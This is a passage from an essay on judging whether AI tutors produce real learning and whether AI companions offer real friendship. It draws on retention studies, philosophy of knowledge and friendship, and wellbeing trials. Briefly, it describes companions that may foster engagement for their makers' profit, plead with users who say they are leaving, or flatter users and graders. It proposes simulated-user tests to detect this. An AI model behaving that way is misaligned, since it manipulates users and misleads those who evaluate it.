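AI users were behind when tested immediately in one study, ahead after a week in another, and behind after 45 days in a third, so delay alone doesn't explain the pattern.

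Study time fits the results better. Barcaui's ChatGPT group spent 3.2 hours preparing, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT group worked for about 16 minutes and the Google group for 24. College students on ALEKS also spent less time on word problems. The Middlebury study is the one in which AI clearly helped, and there students had nothing else to do in the lab and both groups used nearly all of their 35 minutes. Contractor and Reyes say that they measured learning per unit of time, and that students who use AI to finish early could still learn less.

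Barcaui adjusts for study time, which shrinks the gap from 1.1 points out of 10 to 0.65, and takes the remainder as evidence that AI does harm beyond reducing study time. Bergh and Vassar avoid this adjustment because the tool changes how long people work. A student who spends six hours with ChatGPT may be very different from one who spends six hours without it, so comparing them loses the benefit of randomization.

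Students also had different reasons to learn. Contractor and Reyes told students that they would face a test and gave them a lottery ticket for every correct answer. Bergh and Vassar's students were trying to finish code, and nothing they earned depended on what they remembered. I suspect this matters a lot, because a student who expects an unaided test has a reason to ask for an explanation instead of a solution.

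Contractor and Reyes found signs that how students use AI affects how much they retain. They classified 49% of AI users as working with the AI, for example by asking it to explain things, and 32% as having it do the work for them. On a test a week later, the first group scored 0.29 standard deviations higher than students without AI, and the second group scored 0.19 higher. Both estimates are uncertain, and students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have scored higher because they were more motivated.

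*Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?* (Akgun and Toker, 2026) avoids this problem through random assignment. All students first tried questions with AI assistance before the lesson. Some were then assigned to practice recalling the material at intervals, and others to study with AI however they liked. Over seven weeks, the students who practiced recall did better. All of them had used AI, so how people use an assistant can affect retention even when they have the same access to it.

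These explanations are compatible, and nobody has tested them all together. The three experiments that name their model used GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, which are much weaker than today's models. A stronger model can explain things better, but it can also do more of the homework, so it isn't clear whether the results would improve or worsen.

The disagreement between these studies is less of a problem for choosing labels than it looks, because retention should differ when students study differently. In the programming study, assisted scores rose while recall fell. At Middlebury, students with AI scored higher than students without it, but the two groups rated their own knowledge almost identically, so self-ratings would have missed the benefit.

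### Four hard cases

A test can be unaided, supervised and late, and still put the wrong label on a student.

Someone who memorizes the answer key to a physics exam will get full marks if the same questions come up a month later. Getting full marks on those questions after an even longer delay would only show that they have a good memory. This is a reason to write new questions each time, as Contractor and Reyes did.

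Gettier (1963), *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, raises a subtler problem with a counterexample to the idea that knowledge is true belief held for good reason. Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. His belief is true and he has good reason for it, but he doesn't know it, because he is right by luck.

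A student might learn from a normally reliable teacher that you can simplify a fraction by crossing out matching digits. Asked to simplify 16/64, the student crosses out the sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct. They may remember the rule for years and get this question right every time.

A test can also reward a falsehood if its answer key is wrong. If the key says that we taste sweetness only at the tip of the tongue, a student who remembers this scores higher than one who knows better. Testing later makes the problem worse, because it favors the teacher whose students remember the mistake longest. Better timing or supervision can't fix a wrong key. Someone has to check whether its answers are true, for example by putting sugar on the back of their tongue.

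The opposite error is to label real understanding as hollow. A student might follow a proof in June, explain it to a friend, and forget it by September. Yan and colleagues define learning as something that endures, so by their definition the student didn't learn the proof. But it would be strange to say the student never understood it. This matters in practice because forgetting is common. Even the Middlebury students who studied without AI lost nearly 7 points in a week.

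Testing twice helps with this case. A student who passes in June and fails in September probably forgot, but one who fails both times probably never knew. An examiner could also see how quickly the student relearns the proof. With only the later result, as in Barcaui's trial, nobody can tell forgetting from never having known.

### Plato's question

The lucky student and the one with the answer key both have true beliefs, and they get the right answers for as long as they hold them. In Plato's *Meno* (1924), Socrates makes a similar point about the road to Larisa, a Greek city. Someone who has never been there but has the right opinion about which road to take can lead others there just as well as someone who knows the way. Both examples raise the question of what true opinion lacks that knowledge has, and why anyone should prize knowledge more.

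Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, a legendary sculptor whose works ran away unless someone tied them down. True opinions don't stay long either, until someone ties them down with "causal reasoning", which roughly means working out why they are true. They then become knowledge and last.

Socrates' claim that mere opinions fade while knowledge stays is close to an argument for tested retention, since it suggests we could wait a few weeks and see what is left. But Socrates says that opinions last once we have reasons for them, while the test assumes that we have reasons for whatever opinions last. That assumption is false whenever something else makes a belief last. Someone who learned the order of the English kings from a rhyme at age eight may still remember it at eighty, with no idea how historians established it. Retention therefore doesn't show whether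 someone has the reasons that, on Socrates' account, turn an opinion into knowledge.

Philosophers disagree about how much of a loss this is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge*, some hold that the value of true belief "swamps" the value of knowledge, so that knowing a truth adds nothing to believing it. On this view, the rhyme is about as good as a history degree, at least for that list of kings. Others think the special value belongs to understanding. Greco (2021), in *The value of knowledge*, describes Duncan Pritchard's version, on which only understanding counts as a genuine intellectual achievement. *Episteme*, the Greek word usually translated as "knowledge" in philosophy, often meant something closer to understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Jonathan Lear's reading of Aristotle, on which having *episteme* of a thing requires grasping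 its cause or explanation.

I find the second view more convincing for most of what people go to school to learn, and it fits Hooker's ranking of explanatory knowledge above batting averages. If the second view is right, a test of remembered facts alone will leave out much of what matters.

### Transfer and explanation tasks

A good reply is that a delayed test can pose new problems instead of asking for remembered facts. The student who crosses out digits will simplify 12/24 to 1/4 by crossing out the twos, when the right answer is 1/2. A few unfamiliar fractions will expose the rule, although the original question never would. The answer key won't help with new problems either.

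Strevens (2024), in *Grasp and Scientific Understanding*, gives a reason to think that this measures more than flexibility. He argues that understanding requires grasping a correct explanation, not just having one, and that grasping a property is roughly being able to recognize instances of it. For example, a student might recite that an object is in equilibrium when the forces on it balance. A teacher could test whether the student grasps this by showing them a ladder resting against a wall and a ball at the top of its flight. Both are motionless at that instant, but nothing balances gravity's pull on the ball. A student who has only memorized the sentence may well say that both are in equilibrium.

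Explanation tasks catch some cases that new problems would miss. If we ask Smith how he knows about the ten coins, he will say that Jones is getting the job, and the mistake will be obvious.

Later tests of retention can miss understanding that a student gained by luck. Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge?*, argues that understanding can depend on luck in the way Gettier described. For example, a chatbot that invents most of its explanations might happen to give one student a correct one. If the student remembers it, applies it to new problems and can defend every step, no test of the student will reveal the luck. But a developer can test many students on many topics, and most of the chatbot's invented explanations will fail. This kind of luck is therefore a bigger problem for judging whether one person knows one thing than for judging whether a tutor is any good.

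A more practical difficulty is that someone has to grade the explanations. Contractor and Reyes had people with advanced degrees and an AI model score their students' essays. While they had AI, students who let it do the work wrote essays 0.54 standard deviations better than those of students without it. A week later, without AI, their essays were only 0.02 standard deviations better, so students also need to do these tasks unaided. For AI access overall, the clearest gains a week later were in writing style and clarity and in relevance to the question. The gains in accuracy and use of evidence were too uncertain to rely on. Graders may like a smooth explanation for the same reason that students like a smooth lecture. But they are judging the student's work rather than the tutor's, so a tutor can't win them over with flattery.

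## Friendship and reciprocal behavior

An exam can't test friendship, so researchers usually measure reciprocity instead. But there are several kinds of reciprocity, and two people can easily have one without the others.

### Recognition, exchange and care

A researcher can measure mutual recognition by asking two people separately whether they are friends, and exchange by counting the favors each does for the other. Mutual care, in which each person responds to the other's needs without keeping track of favors, is the hardest to measure because it can look the same as exchange. For example, a person might drive someone to the hospital out of worry or to return a favor.

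Two people who were close at school might still name each other as friends even though neither would lend the other fifty dollars. Someone with a long illness might have a friend who does nearly all the cooking and driving, and who would get the same help if their places were swapped. Counting favors would make the second friendship look like exploitation.

Clark and Mills (1979), in *Interpersonal attraction in exchange and communal relationships*, gave the standard account of how exchange differs from care. In an exchange relationship, it is appropriate to give a benefit because you have received one, while in a communal relationship it is appropriate to give one because the other person needs it. In a later chapter on romantic relationships, Mills and Clark add that people in communal relationships also give benefits simply to show concern.

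Strict repayment can therefore be a bad sign. In an example from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, a coworker treats you to a sandwich and you feel you should buy them one the next day. But if someone you are dating surprises you with your favorite sandwich and you offer them $5.50 for it, they will think the relationship is in trouble. Clark and Mills likewise found in experiments that people who wanted a communal relationship with someone liked that person less if the person repaid them for a favor.

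A developer who labeled friendships by how evenly people traded favors would give the highest score to a pair who settle every bill to the cent. Treating balance as a bad sign would be just as wrong, because friends do return favors. Two people who look after each other for decades and have about the same amount of bad luck will end up roughly even without either keeping count.

Some researchers think of friendship as a kind of insurance. In PsyPost, they call this "risk-pooling" and contrast it with the older idea that friends keep a tally of costs and benefits. If they are right, a friendship can be valuable even over years when nobody needs help and a record of favors would be nearly empty, just as fire insurance can be worth having even if the house never burns down.

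Clark and colleagues studied how closely people keep track of someone else's needs. People who wanted an exchange relationship paid more attention to those needs when the other person would have a chance to repay them in kind. The chance of repayment didn't affect how much attention people paid if they wanted a communal relationship. In a second experiment, where nobody could do anything to help, people who wanted a communal relationship still kept better track than those who wanted an exchange relationship. These experiments concerned the relationships people wanted, which may differ from the ones they have, but they suggest that help is better evidence of care when the recipient can't repay it.

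### Aristotle's three friendships

Aristotle divided friendships by what the friends value in them, as the philosopher John Danaher explains in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In a utility friendship, people value what they gain from each other, such as access to a rich friend's money. In a pleasure friendship, they value the enjoyment, as regular tennis partners do. In a character friendship, which Danaher calls "Aristotelian", they share values and interests and make each other better people.

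Danaher lists four conditions that philosophers often attach to character friendship. The friends must really share values and interests, be honest about who they are, see each other as equals, and spend time together in varied circumstances. Few friendships meet all four completely, and Danaher treats them as an ideal.

The kind of friendship determines which evidence is relevant. Two consultants who send each other clients have everything a utility friendship is supposed to provide, and a count of referrals would show it. Danaher points out that a tennis partner could be lying about his job and family without making the tennis any less fun. The same lies would be serious if they came from a character friend.

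A utility friendship is therefore hollow only when someone passes it off as a character friendship. Elder (2016) quotes Aristotle as saying that a man who convinces himself that someone loves him for his character has only himself to blame. But if the other person pretended, the man has more reason to complain than the victim of a counterfeiter, because friendship is worth more than money. These cases are hard to label from behavior, since the lunches and favors might be identical in both. To tell them apart, we would have to know what each person had led the other to believe.

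### Asking people who their friends are

People are often wrong about whether a friendship is mutual, so asking only one of the two, though easy, can give the wrong answer. In *Are You Your Friends’ Friend?*, Almaatouq, Radaelli and colleagues (2016) had 84 students on a management course score every other student from 0 ("I do not know this person") to 5 ("One of my best friends"), with 3 meaning "Friend". The students also predicted the score each of the others would give them. When they scored someone as a friend, they expected that person to do the same in 94% of cases (1,273 of 1,353). But only 413 of the 775 friendships in the class (53%) were mutual.

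The gap between 94% and 53% is probably smaller than it looks. The 94% is a share of nominations, while the 53% appears to be a share of pairs, and every mutual pair contains two nominations. If so, students returned 826 of 1,188 nominations, or about 70%. The 70% is rough because the 94% is based on 1,353 nominations, not 1,188. Some of the mismatches may also be trivial, since a pair counts as one-sided if one student gives a 3 and the other a 2.

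Even so, the students were not good at predicting how others would score them. The score they gave someone correlated at 0.95 with the score they expected back, but the scores that two friends actually gave each other correlated at only 0.36. Students seem to have mostly guessed other people's feelings from their own. In five other surveys, from American, European and Middle Eastern universities, Almaatouq and colleagues found that between 34% and 53% of friendships were mutual. They suggest that people name higher-status acquaintances as friends, and that those acquaintances can be choosier.

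Whether someone considers you a friend may predict their influence on your behavior better than whether you consider them one. The same paper reanalyzes a fitness experiment in which participants had two "buddies" who could see how active they were. Phones recorded the activity, so participants didn't have to report it. Among 76 participants, those whose buddies considered them friends became more active. The estimated effect, measured against a participant's earlier activity, was 0.44 when the participant and buddy named each other as friends and 0.31 when only the buddy did. When only the participant did, it was 0.15, too small to distinguish from zero.

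With so few people, the difference between 0.31 and 0.15 could easily be chance. Some buddies also earned money when the participant became more active, which gave them a financial reason to apply pressure. The experiment shows who can influence whom, but not whether they care about each other. Still, it fits the idea that a developer who wants to know whether users have made friends should ask the supposed friends too.

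### Phone records

Researchers can also observe behavior instead of asking people about their friendships. Nathan Eagle, Alex Pentland and David Lazer recorded how often volunteers called each other and how close together their phones were. According to News@Northeastern's *Network scientist analyzes life's 'digital breadcrumbs'* (2009), these patterns predicted with 95% accuracy which volunteers would identify themselves as friends. Time and place may help distinguish friends from coworkers, since being in the same bar at midnight on Saturday suggests a different relationship from being in the same office on Tuesday morning.

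This is an impressive result, but it can't show that behavior identifies friends better than people do, because the researchers scored the phone data against people's own answers. Whenever a phone record and a volunteer disagreed, the volunteer was counted as right. Those answers had the weakness described above. In the survey from Reality Mining, which supplied the phone data, Almaatouq and colleagues found that only 28 of 82 friendships were mutual.

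In *Reply to Adams*, Eagle, Pentland and colleagues (2010) defend behavioral data by arguing that people remember recent and striking contacts best, while phone logs don't have this bias. They also agree with their critic that the research question should decide what counts as a tie between two people. For someone studying how a fashion or a virus spreads, time spent together may be the right tie to measure. Someone studying friendship has less freedom to choose, and a log without recall bias won't help them if it doesn't measure friendship.

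Phone records also leave out meetings in person and messages on social media, a limitation that *Turnover in close friendships* (2022) acknowledges in its three years of call data. Lazer told News@Northeastern that friendship itself is hard to observe because "it exists in someone's head", and that people can be friends with someone they haven't seen for years.

### Why no record is complete

On the account of friendship in the philosopher Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), even a perfect record of everything one person had done for another, including in person, would leave something out.

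*Restating the claims* (Pettit, 2018) sets out the account again in reply to critics. A friend does you some good, which Pettit calls favor. A fair-weather friend might do you the same good, but a real friend would also have done it if things had gone differently, for example if you had lost your job or become less fun to be around. Pettit thinks we value this even when such changes are extremely unlikely. His example from love is Jack in Oscar Wilde's comedy, who would want his beloved to care for him even if he had a name she disliked.

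If Pettit is right, friendship depends partly on what people would do in situations that never arise, which a record of their behavior can't cover. Someone who is lucky all their life could have a real friend and a fair-weather friend with identical records, so no finite record is enough to tell the two apart.

Pettit argues that we have reason to care about situations that are almost certain not to happen, because we want different things from people than from nature. With a virus, we are content to make harm less likely, so we get vaccinated. But other people can choose to harm us or to stop helping, and we want security against that. This is why we want the law to protect us even from neighbors who wish us well. A friend provides similar security, because a friend doesn't reconsider the friendship each time it becomes inconvenient.

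Pettit requires a friend to help only when they are able to and nothing more important, such as saving someone else's life, stands in the way. The friend's attitude also doesn't have to last forever, which is a particular problem for delayed outcomes. If someone stands by you for five years and then loses interest, an evaluator who measured the outcome in year six would call the whole friendship hollow, although on Pettit's account it may have been genuine for the first five.

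Pettit's account may also be incomplete. In a review of Pettit's book, also titled *The Robust Demands of the Good*, Hurley imagines that someone has permanently conditioned a stranger to favor him, as in *A Clockwork Orange*. The stranger might favor him more reliably than his friends do. Hurley would be glad of the help but wouldn't think he had gained a friend. If that is right, even a record of how someone would act in every possible situation would miss part of what we value.

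### How much a favor tells us

A record that can't settle the question can still change the odds. Suppose we want to know whether someone is a friend or an exploiter, and we learn that they have done some favors. Bayes' rule tells us to multiply the odds we started with by how much likelier those favors are from a friend:

$$\frac{P(\text{friend} \mid \text{favors})}{P(\text{exploiter} \mid \text{favors})} = \frac{P(\text{friend})}{P(\text{exploiter})} \times \frac{P(\text{favors} \mid \text{friend})}{P(\text{favors} \mid \text{exploiter})}$$

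A small favor might be lending an umbrella, and a demanding one might be spending a week looking after someone who is ill.

| What happens | Chance with a friend | Chance with an exploiter | The odds of friendship are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a small favor | 95% | 90% | 1.06 |
| Refuses a small favor | 5% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Does a costly favor | 70% | 10% | 7 |
| Refuses a costly favor | 30% | 90% | 0.33 |

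Ten small favors multiply the odds of friendship by $(0.95/0.90)^{10} \approx 1.7$. If we start at even odds, they raise the chance of friendship to about 63%, while one big favor raises it to about 88%. It would take 36 small favors to match one big favor, and a single refusal to lend an umbrella would more than cancel the effect of lending one ten times.

Even 1.7 is too high, because the calculation treats each small favor as independent evidence, when people's habits make one favor predict the next. If 95% of friends and 90% of exploiters always do small favors, and the rest never do, ten favors are no more informative than one, and the odds change by a factor of only 1.06. A developer could therefore log thousands of small favors and still have very little evidence.

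Favors that require a large sacrifice are much better evidence, but most people rarely need one. A researcher who checks in every month for half a year may never see a friendship tested. Faking an emergency would test it sooner, but that would mean treating a friend badly by lying to them.

### A con artist, an absent friend and an AI companion

The numbers in the table assume that exploiters avoid costly favors. But a con artist who hopes to get $50,000 out of someone has good reason to lend that person $500. If con artists do costly favors 60% of the time, the factor falls from 7 to about 1.2. Con artists may also do small favors more reliably than friends. If a con artist does 99% of small favors and a busy friend does 95%, ten small favors in a row count slightly against friendship.

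The con artist's behavior would expose him once he had nothing left to gain. Even then, an absence of bad behavior proves little. Pettit remarks that a gold-digger whose target loses all his money is still disposed to sponge off him. The gold-digger now lacks the opportunity, so he may show no bad behavior from then on.

The marker fails in the opposite direction when a loyal friend can't visit. Suppose you are in the hospital for a month and your friend is abroad without a visa. A log would show no visits, and someone using the table might treat this as a refusal to do a demanding favor and divide the odds of friendship by three. But a person who can't travel will be absent whether they are a friend or an exploiter, so the absence shouldn't change the odds. This is consistent with Pettit's account, in which friends are expected to help only when they can.

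Labeling a case correctly requires knowing why a favor didn't happen, and phone logs and visitor lists don't record reasons. The second experiment by Clark and colleagues suggests also checking whether the absent friend still keeps track of your needs, for example by remembering the date of the operation and asking how it went. That takes little effort and a con artist could do it too, so it would be only weak evidence, and some cases should be left unlabeled.

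An AI companion that always replies is more reliable at answering messages than a human friend. A friend who answers you at three in the morning loses some sleep, while the companion gives up nothing and would answer any other user just as quickly. If it is certain to reply whether or not it cares about you, each reply multiplies the odds that it cares by 1, so even ten thousand replies are no evidence that it does. A system that inferred friendship from how often two parties were in contact would still rank the companion first. The companion's makers may also profit from keeping users coming back, which is another explanation for its attentiveness.

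An AI companion can offer mutual recognition just as easily, because developers can train it to call every user a friend. It has more trouble with favors that require sacrifice, because it has no money, sleep or free time of its own to give up.

Developers can copy a software companion, as they can't copy a person, and put the copies in situations that a particular user will never face. Simulated users could say, for example, that they are canceling their subscriptions, or that they have made new friends and will have less time to chat. Pleading with them to stay would be a bad sign. Tests like these come closer to what Pettit describes than any diary of favors could, as long as the companion treats simulated users as it treats real ones. They can't resolve Hurley's objection, though, because a companion that passed every test could still be like the conditioned stranger.

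### Is consistent behavior enough?

In *The Philosophical Case for Robot Friendship* (2019), Danaher argues that robots can plausibly be character friends, and that even if they can't, they can fill other friendship roles. In his IEET essay, he responds to the usual objection that a robot has no inner life, so it can't share our values or be honest about who it is. He points out that we have no access to other people's inner lives either. "All we ever have to go on is their performance," he writes. In his view, if a robot performed as well as a human friend over a long time, it would be arbitrary to accept the human and reject the robot.

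Danaher admits that this is hard to accept. His fallback claim, which is easier to accept, is that utility and pleasure friendships also have value and don't have to be mutual. Soldiers in Iraq gave a military funeral, with a 21-gun salute, to a bomb disposal robot named Boomer that had saved their lives. We can understand their attachment without believing that Boomer cared about them. Danaher also thinks that robots could improve friendships between people. If a robot took over the lifting and washing, for instance, an old man and the friend who looks after him might find it easier to see each other as equals.

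Elder worries about robots that people mistake for friends. In Elder's thought experiment, you choose between two lives, knowing that you will forget the choice. Your friends are exactly what they seem in one life and actors in the other, as in *The Truman Show*. The actors never exploit you or betray your confidence, and you never find out, but they don't care about you or enjoy your company. Elder expects most people to choose the real friends, and concludes that the best lives include people who care about each other. Robots in nursing homes can make residents feel less lonely, but Elder thinks that if confused residents take them for friends, we are counterfeiting something more important than money.

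One reader objected that the choice was unfair because the two lives are otherwise the same, so anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that real friendship matters for its own sake will pick the life that has it. Elder replied that a simpler explanation is that we care whether people care about us. This would also explain why we care about our friends' motives when they help us. Another reader pointed out that many preferences are mistaken. Elder agreed that a preference proves nothing by itself, but thinks a theory of friendship still has to explain it.

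The most practical objection was that many nursing home residents have no real friends to choose, and that a robot is better than nothing. Elder conceded that deceiving them might sometimes be the best option available, but insisted that it still has a drawback. Monopoly money is fine in itself, for example, but paying confused patients with it would be wrong even if they never tried to spend it. Elder therefore preferred robots unlikely to fool anyone, such as the robotic seal Paro, to a lifelike robot baby.

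Danaher's critics mostly attack the claim that performance is all we have to go on. Prvulovich (2025), in *Can AI friends escape the charge of parasociality or inauthenticity?*, compares an AI companion to an actor on stage. However good the performance, we don't believe the actor is really in love, because we know it is a play. We also know roughly how language models work, and Prvulovich thinks predicting the next word is very unlikely to produce feelings. Smids (2020), in *Danaher’s Ethical Behaviourism*, makes a similar argument about whether robots have moral status. We infer that a dog is in pain because pain is the best explanation of its yelping. With a robot, we should also consider that someone may have designed it to yelp. Danaher has since broadened what counts as evidence in his theory of moral status, according to *Criticizing Danaher’s Approach to Superficial State Deception*.

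In *Friends are not “electric” (characters)*, Coggins (2025) argues that friendship begins when people stop performing. For example, a gay man who passes as straight at work might invite a trusted colleague to become a friend by telling them the truth, which requires him to drop the act. Coggins argues that a robot has lived through nothing, so anything it confides about its past is fiction. A con artist can also invent a sad childhood, and the listener may never know, so this condition is not much use as a test. But it does describe what the con artist's victim is missing, which is a friend who has stopped performing.

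Danaher is right that we can judge other people only by what we can observe, but it doesn't follow that what we observe is what we value. A doctor may have only symptoms to go on, but the disease is distinct from its symptoms. Danaher's critics rely on the claim that machines don't feel anything, which could stop being true. Elder accepts that Rachel, an android in the film *Blade Runner* with experiences and a point of view of her own, could be a genuine friend.

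For now, the same behavior is much weaker evidence of care from an AI than from a person. If someone gives up a week to look after you, the best explanation is usually that they care, because we know from our own case why people do such things. But we already know that an AI companion is endlessly patient because developers trained it to be. In the favor calculation, an act that multiplies the odds by 7 for a person might multiply them by about 1 for an AI, leaving them roughly unchanged.

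It is easier to find out what the user believes. In a 2025 thesis, Hornsby calls relationships with current robots "quasi-friendships" and distinguishes users who believe the robot is their friend from users who knowingly play make-believe. Only the first group has mistaken a hollow friendship for a real one, and a developer can often tell which group a user is in by asking.

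## Wellbeing measures as a check on both goods

If we can't see whether someone's friend cares about them or whether they understand what they studied, we could look at how their life is going instead. Real friendship and knowledge should do people some good over the years, and more than flattery or copied answers would. A developer could then check both goods with one wellbeing questionnaire, without tracking anyone's phone or setting an exam.

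### What the questions ask

The OECD (2025), which publishes guidelines for measuring well-being in official surveys, distinguishes three components. Life evaluation is a person's judgment of their life as a whole. Surveys typically ask how satisfied you are with your life these days, from 0 to 10. Affect is how a person feels over a short period, such as how happy or worried they were yesterday. Eudaimonia, Greek for flourishing, covers things like purpose, and surveys typically ask whether you find what you do worthwhile. The same person can give very different answers for each component. For example, someone with a newborn might report a miserable day, middling life satisfaction and a very strong sense of purpose.

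Other questionnaires cover many areas of life. Su, Tay and Diener (2014), in *Brief Inventory of Thriving*, ask people to rate their agreement from 1 to 5 with statements such as "There are people I can depend on to help me." According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, their longer Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving covers relationships, engagement, mastery, autonomy, meaning and optimism, as well as satisfaction and feelings. Mastery includes learning, so the inventory touches on knowledge as well as friendship.

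Nearly all wellbeing measures are self-reports, so they are still opinions, though they are collected later and cover more than ratings do. A single charming reply is less likely to change them, but the system may still have charmed the person answering.

Some items are also easier to get wrong than others. If you say that you feel good most of the time, you are probably right. But whether you have people you can depend on is a fact about those people, so the victim of a skilled flatterer will sincerely give the wrong answer. Someone who has copied every assignment may just as sincerely report that they are learning a lot.

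### Reasoning backwards from a better life

The argument for using wellbeing measures is that genuine friendship tends to improve people's lives. An improved life is therefore evidence of genuine friendship, but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how often lives improve without genuine friendship, just as a fever is weaker evidence of flu when many people have fevers from other causes.

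Suppose that 60% of people who make a genuine friend report a better life a year later, compared with 50% of those who only acquire a flatterer. A report of improvement then multiplies the odds that the friend is genuine by 1.2, raising a probability of 50% to about 55%.

The second percentage could easily be that high, because lives improve for many reasons. Even answering the questions may help. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), one group talked to an AI companion every day for a week while a control group only reported how lonely they felt. The control group's loneliness also fell, by about 1.4 points a day on a 100-point scale. The researchers suggest that people may have experienced the daily check-ins as caring. Without a control group, they might have credited the companion with all of the companion group's improvement.

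People also adapt to their circumstances. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, friend-like versions of an AI raised people's mood by 2.5 points out of 100 more than colder versions did, but the boost shrank over the weeks. This fading doesn't by itself show that the friendship was hollow, because people get used to real friends too. Someone who has had the same close friend for twenty years may be no more satisfied than in the year before they met. Adaptation can also hide a loss, as when a widower who has stopped expecting visitors reports that he is quite content.

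People also use the scales differently, so one person may give a 7 to a life that another would call a 9. OECD guidance treats this as a known difficulty but not as a reason to dismiss the data, and researchers can avoid much of it by comparing each person's answers over time. That works only if the person's standards stay the same. Someone who makes their first close friend at forty may realize how lonely they were before and decide that the 7 they used to give should have been a 4. If they now answer 7 again, their score won't show that their life has improved a lot.

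Genuine knowledge may not improve wellbeing. A statistics course might teach someone that the business they have put their savings into can't work. They would know more but feel worse, so the course would score badly on a wellbeing measure.

### Inventories that already ask about friends

Inventories of thriving usually contain questions about relationships, so using one to check a friendship is partly circular. If a wellbeing score includes someone's answer about whether they have people they can depend on, the score isn't independent evidence that their friends are dependable.

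On an objective-list theory such as Hooker's, friendship is part of well-being, so an inventory that left it out would be incomplete. Removing the relationship items would make the inventory a more independent check on friendship, but it would also remove the answers most likely to change when someone makes a friend.

*Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) shows how much the choice of questions can matter. The study sorted 467 people who used AI socially into five groups, partly by how close they felt to it. These groups accounted for 34% of the variation in "relatedness need satisfaction", meaning how far talking to the AI made people feel close and cared for, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can meet immediate relational needs without resolving a wider disconnection from other people. They may be right, but part of the gap between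 the two figures was almost guaranteed, because people who feel close to an AI will tend to say that talking to it makes them feel close.

### A year with Character.AI

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about 12 months later. Each time, they measured how intensively people used the chatbots, whether they used them for companionship and how much they confided in them. They measured well-being by averaging six items from the Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, each on a 7-point scale.

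People who used the chatbots heavily at the start tended to still use them heavily a year later, and heavier use at the second survey was associated with lower well-being. The indirect effect of early use through continued use was about −0.03 standard deviations for intensity and −0.02 each for companionship and confiding. Apart from this indirect effect, early use had no clear link with later well-being.

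The researchers then looked at time spent with other people in person. An indirect effect is the product of two links. People whose use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others, and each standard deviation of time with others went with about 0.14 more well-being:

$$-0.17 \times 0.14 \approx -0.02$$

A difference of 0.02 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 49th percentile. A developer would need data from a great many users to detect effects this small, and could infer almost nothing about any one user from them.

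Zhang and colleagues' estimates give no reason to think that lower in-person interaction explains most of the link between chatbot use and well-being. For intensity of use, the part of the link that ran through in-person interaction was estimated at −0.02, and the part that remained was more than twice as large, at −0.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person interaction is the main explanation because the remaining part was not statistically significant, but that only means the estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero.

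The link between in-person time and well-being is also partly circular, because three of the six well-being items measure loneliness, belonging and support from other people. If seeing more of your friends improved each of those scores by one point and changed nothing else, your average would rise by half a point. We can't tell from the combined score whether people's lives went better in any other way.

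Attrition, the loss of participants between surveys, is another serious problem. Of the 743 people who didn't return, about 700 had left Prolific, the website the researchers used to recruit them. Those who came back had been less happy at the first survey and had used chatbots less intensively than those who didn't, so a simple before-and-after comparison is misleading. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but some of that drop must come from losing happier people.

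Zhang and colleagues adjusted for dropout with a standard method that estimates how likely each person was to return. The method can't fully correct for reasons for dropping out that nobody measured. For example, if some heavy users stopped filling in surveys because they found a partner or a demanding job, the heavy users who remained would make heavy use look worse than it was.

Even with everyone present, the design couldn't establish cause. The second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and well-being at the same time. Someone who became depressed in month eight might have stopped seeing friends and started talking to a chatbot as a result. The first survey didn't ask about in-person time, so we don't know whether heavy users had cut back on seeing people or had always seen fewer. Another analysis replaced people's later chatbot use with estimates of their use during the year.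 The closer these estimates were to the use reported at the start, the weaker the link with well-being became. We would expect this either if chatbot use did harm only while it continued or if unhappiness came first and led to the use.

### What the trials found

Random assignment avoids the bias that arises when people choose for themselves whether to use a chatbot. In another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, people spent 15 minutes with an AI companion, with a stranger, on YouTube or doing nothing. In *A random human peer is better than a highly supportive chatbot* (Li, 2025), 296 first-semester students spent two weeks texting a chatbot called Sam, texting a randomly chosen fellow student or writing short journal entries.

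In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks.

| Trial | When people answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one session | Right afterwards | Loneliness fell by about 7 points out of 100 with the companion and with the stranger, and rose by 5 for people doing nothing |
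| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | Before and after each daily session | Loneliness was about 6 points lower after sessions than before |
| Li | After two weeks | Only students who texted another student became less lonely |
| Kirk and colleagues | After each conversation, and after four weeks | Friend-like AI improved mood at first, but emotional and social health were no better than with colder AI |
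| Zhao and colleagues | During the two weeks, and two weeks later | People who gave up AI for longer were less lonely, with no clear change in wider well-being |

Timing explains some of the apparent contradiction between these results, because the companion did best when people answered within minutes of talking to it. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better if you ask them right after the interaction. De Freitas (2026) agrees in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that the relief in his week-long trial was temporary and did not build up across sessions. A developer who asked about loneliness at the end of each session could therefore approve a companion that did not reduce loneliness over two weeks.

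UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) also reports that students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot, Sam, than after writing in a journal. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but students more often returned empathy to a person. Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. This fits the idea that mutual care matters in friendship, although the trial didn't separate the effect of giving support from the other differences between a student and a chatbot.

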